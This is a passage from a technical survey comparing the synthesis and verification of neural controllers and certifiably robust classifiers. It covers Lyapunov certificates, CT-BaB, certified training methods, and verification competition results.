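The largest system that Wu, Clark and colleagues seemed to have verified was an aircraft with six state variables, but Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The verifier was supposed to skip only a small box around the target, where every variable is below 0.1 in size. Instead, it skipped every state in which at least one variable was below 0.1, which is almost half of the region by volume. The solver's proof was correct for the condition in the code, but it did not cover those states. Once Wu, Clark and colleagues corrected the code, it could no longer finish training on the aircraft, so their largest verified system became a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables.

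Yang and colleagues made two changes. The first concerns where V has to fall. Earlier methods required it to fall throughout a box and then looked for the largest set V(x) < ρ inside the box. The new condition is that, for every x in the box, at least one of these holds:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box

States with a high V are now exempt from the condition, which removes the endless loop in the weak-motor example. If V(x) = x² and ρ = 0.5, the condition applies only to states within about 0.71 of the target, and the first candidate passes.

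The new condition can also certify a larger region. Yang and colleagues give the example of a point in a square that moves 10% closer to the center at every step, with V as the squared distance from the center. The older condition certifies only the largest circle that fits in the square, which covers 79% of its area, while the new one certifies the whole square. For a drone with six state variables, synthesis worked only under the new condition. Under the older one, attacks kept finding counterexamples throughout training.

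The second change was to leave the verifier out of the training loop. Yang and colleagues look for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation most. A GPU can do this for thousands of states at once. This search can miss counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN checks the controller after training, using several runs to find the largest ρ it can certify.

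They report these verification times for their own controllers:

| System | State variables in the loop | Controller layers | Lyapunov function | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 layers of 8 neurons | neural | 33 seconds |
| Car following a path | 2 | 4 layers of 8 neurons | neural | 39 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 layers of 8 neurons | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
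| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 3 layers of 8 neurons | quadratic | 94 seconds |
| Drone with a distance sensor | 8 | 2 layers of 8 neurons | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

In the last two systems, the controller doesn't receive the whole state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from the measurements. The proof must also account for the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. Because the observer carries its estimate from one step to the next, this problem differs from the one Löfberg and Liu studied, where the controller has no memory.

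The drones have the smallest controllers but took by far the longest to verify, so the number of state variables seems to matter more here than the number of neurons. The verifier splits on its inputs, which works best when there are few inputs. Yang and colleagues say the number of state variables is their method's main limitation. Their reported times cover only verification, not the whole synthesis.

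The pendulum with the angle sensor was also a harder test than earlier pendulums. Its motor can produce at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, while earlier methods allowed more than eight times that torque.

Other methods have since adopted attacks that take little compute. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses them to train controllers for systems whose parameters vary, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* combines several kinds of attack with counterexamples from an SMT solver. The CT-BaB method trains on guaranteed bounds instead.

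### Reusing certificates across many agents

If the number of state variables is the main obstacle, one option is to split a large system into small ones. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, do this for lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. Their goal is string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

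Each vehicle has its own Lyapunov function, which depends only on that vehicle's state. The neighbors enter through the condition on how the function changes. For example, the condition might be

V₂(next) ≤ 0.5·V₂ + 0.4·V₁ + a term for outside disturbances

where vehicle 1 drives ahead of vehicle 2. The factors 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 0.9. If this is true for every vehicle and no V is above 10, then without new disturbances none can be above 9 after the next step, however many vehicles there are. Each condition involves only one vehicle and its neighbors, so the verifier never has to consider the whole line at once.

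Training adjusts the controllers, the Lyapunov functions and the factors together, and stops when a verifier finds no more counterexamples. It starts from controllers that already perform well and penalizes changes to them. All the networks have three layers, with 64 neurons per hidden layer. In the runs Zhou and colleagues show, training took two rounds of adjustment and verification for the vehicles, three for the drones and six for the power grid.

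Vehicles with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbors can share a certificate, so the program needs to verify only one of each kind. For 10 vehicles, sharing certificates reduced the total time from 1,773 to 1,108 seconds. For 50 vehicles, it still took 1,108 seconds, while full retraining and verification did not finish within four hours. Sharing certificates also handled 20 drones in about 20 minutes, while the full method timed out with only six.

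The saving depends on repetition. A line of 50 vehicles, all different, would need 50 separate checks, and its certificates would be harder to find because each has to be compatible with those of neighboring vehicles. The proof also relies on a neural model of the dynamics. Zhou and colleagues require a margin to cover the model's errors, but calculating it means knowing in advance how sharply the true system can respond to small changes.

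### Building part of the proof into the network

Another way to simplify the search is to choose a certificate that meets some of the conditions automatically. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several such designs. The most successful is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet. It contains a network G that can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and defines

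V(x) = ½·|G(x) − G(0)|²

This V lies between 0.125|x|² and 2|x|² whatever the weights are, so it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Training and verification only have to ensure that V falls as the system runs.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the designs on a pendulum and a car following a path, each with two state variables. The controllers had 177 adjustable parameters, and the neural Lyapunov functions had between 321 and 342. They ran each design five times on each system, for up to 15 minutes each time. The loop used gradient attacks during training and, at the end of each round, a MILP solver or a version of it that allows quadratic terms.

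On the pendulum, the PLNet passed verification in the first round of all five runs. An ordinary network with a small added term to keep it positive needed 9.4 rounds on average. The total times were similar, at 259 and 274 seconds, partly because the PLNet takes longer to train. However, the PLNet certified a region more than five times as large.

The simplest design, V(x) = xᵀPx, did almost as well and was faster. It also passed in the first round every time, averaging 159 seconds for the pendulum and 73 seconds for the car. On the pendulum, its certified region was less than half the size of the PLNet's. On the car, the two regions were about equal at first, but the simple function ended up with more than twice the area after the program extended the region outward without retraining. A more flexible certificate is therefore not always better, which may also be why Yang and colleagues used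 quadratic functions for their largest systems.

All of these runs began with a linear controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that training both networks from random weights often fails, so they first train the neural controller to imitate a standard linear one, designed for a linear approximation of the system near the target. They then train the Lyapunov function for that controller, and finally adjust both together. The neural search therefore starts near the solution of a linear problem that computers can solve efficiently. As in the work of Wu, Clark and colleagues, the final check leaves out a small area around the target, so it doesn't prove that the system converges to the target exactly.

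## Can training produce networks that are easy to verify?

A verifier cannot change the network it is given, but an engineer can train the network to be easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified one digit classifier almost 40 times faster than another of the same size, only because the two were trained differently. Certified training is designed to make networks easier to verify by including a verifier's calculation in the training objective.

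### Replacing "for all" with a formula

Robust training looks for weights θ that keep the loss (the training error) low even after the worst allowed change to each input. It minimizes the average, over the training inputs x, of

the largest loss(θ, x′) for any x′ near x

Computing this largest loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst x′ that an attack can find, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound on the largest loss, computed by bound propagation. The bound is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. Once the bound for an input is low enough, the network is provably robust at that input.

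The network for |x| from the discussion of verifiers shows what this does to the weights. Suppose one weight, w, is adjustable:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The output must again stay below 1.5. For any w from 0 to 1, the largest output is 1, so the property holds. The interval method bounds the two terms separately and gets 1 + w, which is too high for a proof when w is 1. Adversarial training does not favor a smaller w, because reducing w would not lower the worst output. Certified training reduces w, because each reduction lowers the bound. Once w is below 0.5, the interval method proves the property in one pass. But the network then no longer computes |x|, since at x = −1 it outputs less than 0.5 instead of 1.

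### Interval training and mixed losses

Interval bounds are usually much looser than CROWN's linear bounds, yet the leading certified training methods use them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traces how these methods developed. The original method gradually widens the allowed changes to the input, sometimes over hundreds of passes through the data, because training is otherwise unstable. At the same time, it shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the loss computed from the interval bounds.

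Newer methods combine the interval bound with an attack. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

α·(loss from the interval bound) + (1 − α)·(loss at the worst point the attack finds)

where α is between 0 and 1. In the example, if the output itself serves as the loss, the interval bound is 1 + w and the attack finds 1, so the total is 1 + αw. With α = 0.1, the pressure to reduce w is a tenth of what it is in pure interval training, and w can stay closer to the value the task needs. The interval method may then fail, but a verifier that can split will still succeed. Even at w = 1, one split at x = 0 is enough.

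SABR, another mixed method, computes the interval bound only on a small box around the worst point the attack finds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, change the attack term instead. They train a "teacher" network against attacks, then train a second network to give attacked images the same class probabilities the teacher gives the unaltered ones. Their method improved certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over one that copies the teacher's internal features.

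A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a verifier still has to prove the network safe after training, even when the mixed loss is low.

### What provability costs in accuracy

The table lists ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, for CIFAR-10 (small photos in 10 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the label. Color values run from 0 to 255, so "2/255" means an attacker may change each value by up to 2.

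| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, as published in 2021 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 48.9% / 35.0% | 25.9% / 17.9% |
| Interval training, retuned in 2026 | 71.4% / 55.5% | 52.6% / 35.1% | 34.2% / 20.8% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| MTL-IBP, networks from the 2026 competition | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.2% / 27.8% |

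The last row comes from Ladner and colleagues and the others from Kaulen and colleagues. For comparison, Mirman, Baader and Vechev note in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that the best ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Those classifiers are larger, so certified training does not account for the whole difference.

Mixed losses have clearly helped for changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by only about half a percentage point since 2021, and nearly all the improvement has been in ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled.

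Even these numbers are probably too optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results for 2/255 got worse for every method.

Finding good settings also takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. Verifying the most promising MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 then took 1,311 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still came out best. The researchers recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than continuing to raise time limits to certify a few more images.

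### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds can produce lower certified accuracy, even though loose bounds cause proofs to fail. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bounds. Interval training reached a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while training with CROWN's much tighter bounds reached 70.2%. A method whose bounds are provably tighter than intervals reached 83.7%.

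With a perfect optimizer, training with a tighter bound could not give worse results than training with a looser one. At the best weights for the looser bound, the tighter bound certifies at least as many images, so its own best weights can't do worse. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find those weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make the search harder.

The first problem is discontinuity. For an undecided ReLU, the tested version of CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 0 if the input range reaches at least as far below zero as above it, and to 1 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 0.999. The lower line is then 0, so the lower bound on the output is 0. If training moves the upper limit to 1.001, the lower line becomes the input itself, and the lower bound drops to −1. The gradient before the jump does not reflect this change.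 Interval bounds do not have these jumps.

Some bounds also depend on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. DeepZ, another linear method, uses the slope u/(u − l) for both lines, where l and u are the neuron's limits. These limits depend on the weights of all the earlier layers, so a small change in one weight can alter many slopes. Training with DeepZ reached 69.8%. Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove these flaws by modifying the tighter bounds, but fixing one property often made another worse.

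Loose bounds also matter less in training because the network adapts to them. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that interval training produces networks with comparatively tight interval bounds. In the |x| example, the interval bound exceeds the true maximum by w, and training reduces w.

### Networks that are easy to verify exist, but can be hard to build

In that example, the network became easy to verify by computing a different function. It could have kept the function by adding a layer:

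g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

This network also computes |x| between −1 and 1. The interval method gives a range of 0 to 2 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the input to the outer ReLU lies between −1 and 1 and its output lies between 0 and 1. The resulting range for g(x), 0 to 1, is exact because the extra layer caps the output at 1.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends an earlier proof for ReLU networks to most common types of neurons. For any continuous function on a bounded region that includes its edges, and any tolerance, some network approximates the function within that tolerance and lets interval arithmetic compute nearly the right output range for every box of inputs. Therefore, wherever a robust classifier exists, there is also a good network that interval arithmetic can certify.

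But the network in their proof can be enormous. The construction divides the input region into a grid and may need a separate group of neurons for each cell. Dividing each input's range into ten intervals requires up to 100,000 groups for five inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels.

Wang and colleagues also show that no efficient construction works in general, unless P = NP. Choosing the cap in the formula for g required knowing that the largest output is 1, and in general even estimating the largest output is hard. For a network with outputs between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 always gives the largest and smallest outputs to within 0.5, but estimating them with any smaller error is NP-hard. If a program could quickly turn every network into an equivalent one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single interval pass over the new network would solve this problem. Building a provably robust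 network can therefore be hard even when a robust one is already available.

This result does not show that synthesis is harder than verification. With an instant verifier, a program could estimate the largest output by checking whether it exceeds 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. The result also concerns copying a given function, while certified training can choose any function that fits the data.

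Mirman and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic has limits that no amount of training can overcome. They give a data set of three points on a line for which no ReLU network can be proved robust with interval arithmetic right up to the boundaries between the classes. Wang and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this because it requires some distance between the regions where the label must not change.

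For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is stricter. Suppose the points on the line are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and each label must hold within a distance r of its point, where r is at most 1. Interval arithmetic can't prove that any such network meets this requirement once there are 2/r + 5 points (rounded up). For r = 0.1, that is 25 points, even though neighboring regions are 1.8 apart and some of these networks do classify the points robustly.

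The reason is that interval arithmetic ignores cancellation. To alternate between labels, the network's output has to zigzag. Suppose it starts with a slope of 1, and each turn adds a neuron that contributes a slope of −2 or +2 from that point on. After ten turns, the true slope is 1 again, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gets 1 + 10·2 = 21. Making some neurons active before their turn instead of after it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

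Mirman and colleagues argue that these limits explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but the connection is weaker than they claim. Image benchmarks test deep networks for robustness within a fixed distance, and neither theorem covers that combination. The three-point theorem covers deep networks but requires robustness right up to the boundaries, while the theorem for fixed distances covers only networks with one hidden layer.

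### Certified training for controllers

An image classifier needs bounds only on small boxes around particular images, but a controller's certificate has to hold throughout a region, where the bounds may be too loose to guide training.

Training to minimize a verifier's bound can make the one-weight controller unsafe. Its next state is 1.2x − θx, and the safe gains θ run from 0.2 to 2.2. If the interval method bounds the two terms separately for x between −1 and 1, the upper bound on the next state is 1.2 + θ. Minimizing this bound reduces θ to 0, which is outside the safe range.

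Cutting the interval into four equal pieces fixes this. For x between 0.5 and 1, the next state lies between 0.6 − θ and 1.2 − 0.5θ. Training now increases θ until it reaches 0.4, and every gain from 0.4 to 1.6 passes on all four pieces. With finer pieces, the range of provable gains approaches the true range.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, developed a method called CT-BaB that makes such cuts during training. It uses the same stability condition as Yang and colleagues, who trained on individual counterexamples. For the drone with a distance sensor, CT-BaB works as follows:

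1. The program divides the region into 44,032 boxes.
2. For each box, it computes an upper bound on how badly any state in the box violates the condition. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function to lower these bounds.
3. After each pass through the data, it halves every box whose bound is still above zero. It picks the variable to split by checking which choice gives the lowest loss.
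4. By the end of training, there are about 20 million boxes, and 94% of them pass without further splitting.
5. The verifier α,β-CROWN starts from these boxes and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved the condition everywhere.

The loss also includes a small term for violations found by attacks and a penalty for a small region of attraction. Without this penalty, training could satisfy the condition by making the certified region almost empty.

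Shi and colleagues also ran Yang and colleagues' code to compare training times. The last column gives the volume of the certified region of attraction:

| System | Method | Training | Verification | Total | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Yang and colleagues | 8.4 minutes | 33 seconds | 8.9 minutes | 239 |
| Pendulum | CT-BaB | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 505 |
| Drone, full state | Yang and colleagues | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.24 hours | 3.29 |
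| Drone, full state | CT-BaB | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 1.51 hours | 54.39 |
| Drone, distance sensor | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours | 9.02 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Drone, distance sensor | CT-BaB | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the drone whose controller receives the full state, verification became about 80 times faster, but training took 11 times longer. The total time rose slightly, but the region became 16 times larger. For the drone with the distance sensor, the total time fell by more than two thirds and the region became 164 times larger.

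The verification time for that drone depends on work done during training. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole region instead of the 20 million boxes, it had not finished after 12 hours. CT-BaB therefore moves part of the proof into training, so verification time alone understates the total computation required.

The increases in volume also correspond to much smaller increases in width. The drone with the distance sensor has eight variables in its loop, so a region with 164 times the volume is on average only 1.9 times wider in each direction. The other drone has six variables, so a region with 16 times the volume is about 1.6 times wider.

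CT-BaB also worked on the six-variable aircraft, where the corrected version of Wu, Clark and colleagues' code fails to train. Training took an hour and verification took 16 seconds.

CT-BaB trains with CROWN-style bounds on the output and interval bounds on the hidden layers. This combination did worse than pure interval training in Jovanović and colleagues' experiment, but it works in CT-BaB, possibly because small boxes leave fewer ReLUs undecided, so the bounds can jump in fewer places.

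Shi and colleagues tested only systems with up to eight variables and controllers with eight neurons per hidden layer. They call the systems' low dimension a limitation and suggest that splitting on neurons during training might help overcome it.

### Penalizing undecided ReLUs

A less drastic approach leaves the main training objective alone and adds a penalty for whatever slows the verifier down. For exact verifiers, that is mostly undecided ReLUs. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add this term for each neuron:

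−tanh(1 + l·u)

Here l and u are the limits on the neuron's input, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The product l·u is negative exactly when the ReLU is undecided. Limits of −1 and 1 give a penalty of 0, while limits of 0.5 and 2.5 give about −0.98. Reducing the penalty therefore pushes both limits to the same side of zero. Xiao and colleagues first sped up verification by setting many weights to zero, and adding the penalty then made it another 4 to 13 times faster.

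*SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to barrier certificates. An exact verifier for a ReLU certificate has to check each linear piece of the network along the edge of the certified safe set. SEEV adds a training penalty that reduces the number of pieces there without penalizing complexity elsewhere.

Training can also make the proof easier by gradually increasing the number of steps it must cover. In their work on verified reinforcement learning, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik first train a controller that is provably safe for a few steps, then lengthen the horizon, reusing information from earlier proofs in each new one. When no single controller can be proved safe from every starting state, they train several, each for its own set of starting states. They model the system's dynamics with a trained network, so the proof applies to a real system only if that network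 describes it accurately.

### Verification can still time out

Certified training does not always make verification fast. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, about 5%, were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. These checks alone used more than 800 hours of computing.

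The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% and was highest for a wide network trained for changes of up to 2/255. This network had higher ordinary accuracy than the standard version (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). If all the images that timed out are robust, true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard version. The wide network might therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not determine this within the time limit.

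## Do measured results show synthesis scaling worse than verification?

Measured results don't clearly show synthesis scaling worse than verification. Among closed-loop systems, recent proofs for synthesized controllers cover about as many state variables as proofs for given ones, and studies that time both tasks on the same system give mixed results. Network sizes do suggest a gap. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the controllers that Shi and colleagues synthesized with CT-BaB have eight neurons per hidden layer. However, this comparison is weak evidence because the two results concern very different questions.

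The table below combines four sets of results. The competition results come from Ladner and colleagues and are for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER, their new verifier for closed loops. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Cersyve, which finds a safety certificate for a given controller. Shi and colleagues searched for the controller and the certificate together.

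| Task | Size | What the proof covers | Time | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a large image classifier | 150,528 inputs, 138 million parameters | small changes to one image | average limit 20 minutes | 18 of 18 proved | Ladner and colleagues |
| Check two small vision transformers | 3,072 inputs, about 70,000 parameters | small changes to one image | limit 100 seconds | 123 of 200 proved | Ladner and colleagues |
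| Check aircraft collision avoidance | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | ranges of flight states | limit 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 refuted | Ladner and colleagues |
| Check a drone's stability | 6 state variables, 275 parameters | rings around the target state | average limit under 30 seconds | 68 proved, 12 refuted | Ladner and colleagues |
| Check safety certificates | 2 to 6 state variables, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | the whole state space | under 3 seconds each | 6 proved, 6 refuted | Ladner and colleagues |
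| Check a cruise controller | 6 state variables, 50 steps | a set of starting states | 0.5 seconds | proved | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Check a navigation controller | 4 state variables, 30 steps | a set of starting states | 14 minutes | proved | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Check a quadrotor controller | 12 state variables, 50 steps | a set of starting states | – | no tool succeeded | Akinwande and colleagues |
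| Find a certificate for a robot arm | 6 state variables, 2 hidden layers of 32 neurons | 40% of the safe states | 14 minutes after initial training | proved at the 15th check | Yang, Hu and colleagues |
| Find a certificate for a robot dog | 5 state variables, 2 hidden layers of 32 neurons | 87% of the safe states | 11 minutes after initial training | proved at the 2nd check | Yang, Hu and colleagues |
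| Find a controller and certificate for a drone with a distance sensor | 8 variables, 8 neurons per hidden layer | a region around the target state | 2.8 hours | proved | Shi and colleagues |

### What verifiers settled in the 2026 competition

The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 categories, with an average time limit of under two and a half minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Nearly all of the other 209 involved networks that process images. α,β-CROWN settled every instance in the collision avoidance, drone and safety certificate categories.

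A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have almost 2,000 times fewer parameters than the large image classifier, but α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of their instances. The category excludes images that a simple method could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but the category also excludes most images with counterexamples, so the results cannot show whether those proofs are correct.

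α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of the instances in its second-hardest category, which consists of classifiers from certified training. The category's creator deliberately took 18 of the 60 instances from checks that were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. These percentages can therefore be used to compare tools, but they don't show how often verification succeeds on typical networks.

Finding a counterexample is usually much easier than finding a proof. One entry, SuperSimple, ran a standard attack, then CROWN and then α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,982. Synthesis must end with a proof, so it always includes the harder part of verification.

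One category in the competition tests networks much like those in the hardness proofs. Its 100 networks encode random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas can be made true. Four tools settled all 100. Verification is therefore manageable for these formulas at this size, even though it is coNP-complete in general. The competition has no matching category for "there is, for all" formulas, so we can't tell from its results whether the extra quantifier makes the problem harder in practice.

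Verifiers have also improved quickly. In 2017, Reluplex spent about 110 hours proving a single property for most of the collision avoidance networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances from the same set of networks, each within 116 seconds. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

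The drone category shows that the number of parameters can be a poor measure of difficulty. Its network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Two other tools found some counterexamples but no proofs. The category may favor α,β-CROWN, because the team behind that tool proposed it. But it also requires each proof to cover a large part of the state space, unlike the image categories.

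### Spreading one network over several GPUs

A verifier on a single GPU can reach its memory limit before its time limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its first-layer weights take up about 4 gigabytes, and running CROWN on the network used a peak of 26.8 gigabytes.

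They tried two ways of sharing the work between two GPUs. The first splits both the weights and the matrices that CROWN builds as it works backward through the network, which cut peak memory to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But in deeper networks, calculating tight bounds for the inner neurons would require a lot of communication between the GPUs, so the program uses interval bounds instead. The final bounds were still correct but became looser with depth, and were off by up to 792 in the deepest network they tested.

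The second method stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the program needs it. Its bounds are identical to those from one GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for the larger of the competition's two classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes.

During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes α for each neuron take up most of the memory, not the weights. The second method doesn't split these slopes, so it doesn't reduce the memory they use. Neither method reduces the number of branch-and-bound splits a proof needs.

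### Verifying whole loops

Closed-loop verification is the closest counterpart to controller synthesis. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for systems that change over time, has a category for neural controllers. Akinwande and colleagues converted the systems in the 12 instances from 2025 to discrete time steps, then ran CLIPPER and five other tools on them.

CLIPPER chains one copy of the loop per step into a single graph. It bounds the nonlinear dynamics between linear functions, much as CROWN bounds a ReLU between two lines. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a neuron or the range of a state variable. It can split a state variable at any step, not only at the start, which made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume on two test systems with the same number of pieces.

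Eight of the 12 specifications are true. CLIPPER proved six of those eight, and CORA, the next best tool, proved five. Progress has been fast here too. For a unicycle model with four state variables, an older MILP-based tool took four and a half hours, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, and CORA took 13 seconds.

No tool proved the other two specifications. One is for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and the other is for a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. CLIPPER processed an airplane with 12 state variables in 15 seconds, but the airplane's specification is false, so the result is not a safety proof.

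The largest proofs from CLIPPER and Cersyve cover six state variables, and CT-BaB's largest covers eight. This comparison doesn't show the huge size gap seen between the image classifier and the synthesized controllers. The similar sizes don't make synthesis as easy as verification, because CLIPPER has to follow a controller it is given for up to 50 steps, while a synthesis program can choose a controller that is easy to verify and use a certificate to reduce the proof to a single step.

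### Timing the search and the check on the same system

Cersyve allows a more direct comparison. Its certificate is a value function V, which estimates the worst violation of the safety limits that will ever occur from a given state. As with a barrier certificate, every state with V ≤ 0 must be safe, and a system that starts in this set of states must never leave it.

The program first trains V on random states, then runs the usual loop of finding counterexamples and retraining. It uses attacks to find counterexamples until they turn up almost none, then calls a MILP solver. In the table, "search" covers everything after the initial training except the final successful check. The last column gives a simulation-based estimate of the share of truly safe states that the certificate covers.

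| System | State variables | Dynamics | Search | Final check | Search ÷ check | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 28.5 s | 0.5 s | 57 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 31.4 s | 3.9 s | 8 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | 175.0 s | 11.6 s | 15 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 184.7 s | 1.4 s | 132 | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | 55.3 s | 2.9 s | 19 | 91% |
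| Cart and pole | 4 | nonlinear | 83.3 s | 171.5 s | 0.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | 321.7 s | 48.2 s | 7 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | 333.7 s | 311.9 s | 1.1 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 853.8 s | 5.5 s | 155 | 40% |

The search took longer than the final check on eight of the nine systems. But the evidence is mixed on whether synthesis scales worse, which depends on how fast each time grows. Among the systems with linear dynamics, going from two state variables to six made the search 30 times longer and the check 11 times longer. Among those with nonlinear dynamics, going from the pendulum to the robot dog made the search 11 times longer and the check 80 times longer.

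These systems differ in much more than size, so neither comparison is strong evidence. The certificates also cover different shares of the safe states. The robot arm's certificate took the longest to find and covers only 40%, so the times probably understate how much harder the search became.

Yang, Hu and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small value network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. To speed this up, they add a penalty during training that encourages nearby states to activate the same neurons, so the solver has fewer linear pieces to check. Without such a penalty, synthesis failed for both the cart-pole and the robot dog.

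The ratios also depend on the verifier. Yang, Hu and colleagues chose a basic MILP solver because they expected more advanced tools to do worse on such small networks. In the competition's Cersyve category, however, α,β-CROWN solved each of the 12 instances in under three seconds. A faster verifier speeds up the final check but only part of the search.

Whether training or the final check takes longer also depends on how much of the proof the synthesis method builds during training. With the method of Yang, Dai and colleagues, the check for the drone with a distance sensor took 71 times as long as training. With CT-BaB, training for the same drone took 2.5 times as long as the check.

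Cersyve and CT-BaB together report separate training and verification times for only 12 systems, none with more than eight variables. Yang, Dai and colleagues reported only verification times in their own paper, and Zhou and colleagues reported combined training and verification times for their lines of vehicles.

### What distorts the comparison

Verification looks stronger than it is because each proof covers only a small region of the possible inputs. In the vision transformer category, each of an image's 3,072 color values may change by up to 1/255 of its range in either direction, so a proof covers about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. A controller's certificate has to cover a far larger share of the possible states.

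Selective reporting has the opposite effect and makes synthesis look easier. Competitions publish every timeout, but papers on synthesis mostly present systems on which the method worked. Yang, Hu and colleagues are unusually open about this and describe four ways their program can fail:

- Retraining never gets rid of all the counterexamples that the attacks find.
- The attacks find nothing, but the verifier keeps finding counterexamples.
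- The verifier runs out of time.
- The certified region shrinks until nothing is left.

Only the third is a failure of verification alone. The paper does not say how often each one occurs.

Cersyve's times are also weak evidence of how long it takes to find a controller, because Cersyve never changes the controller, which is a simple linear rule in eight of the nine tasks. It searches for a certificate instead. Verifying that a given controller is safe for all time also requires a certificate, so this search could just as well count as part of verification.

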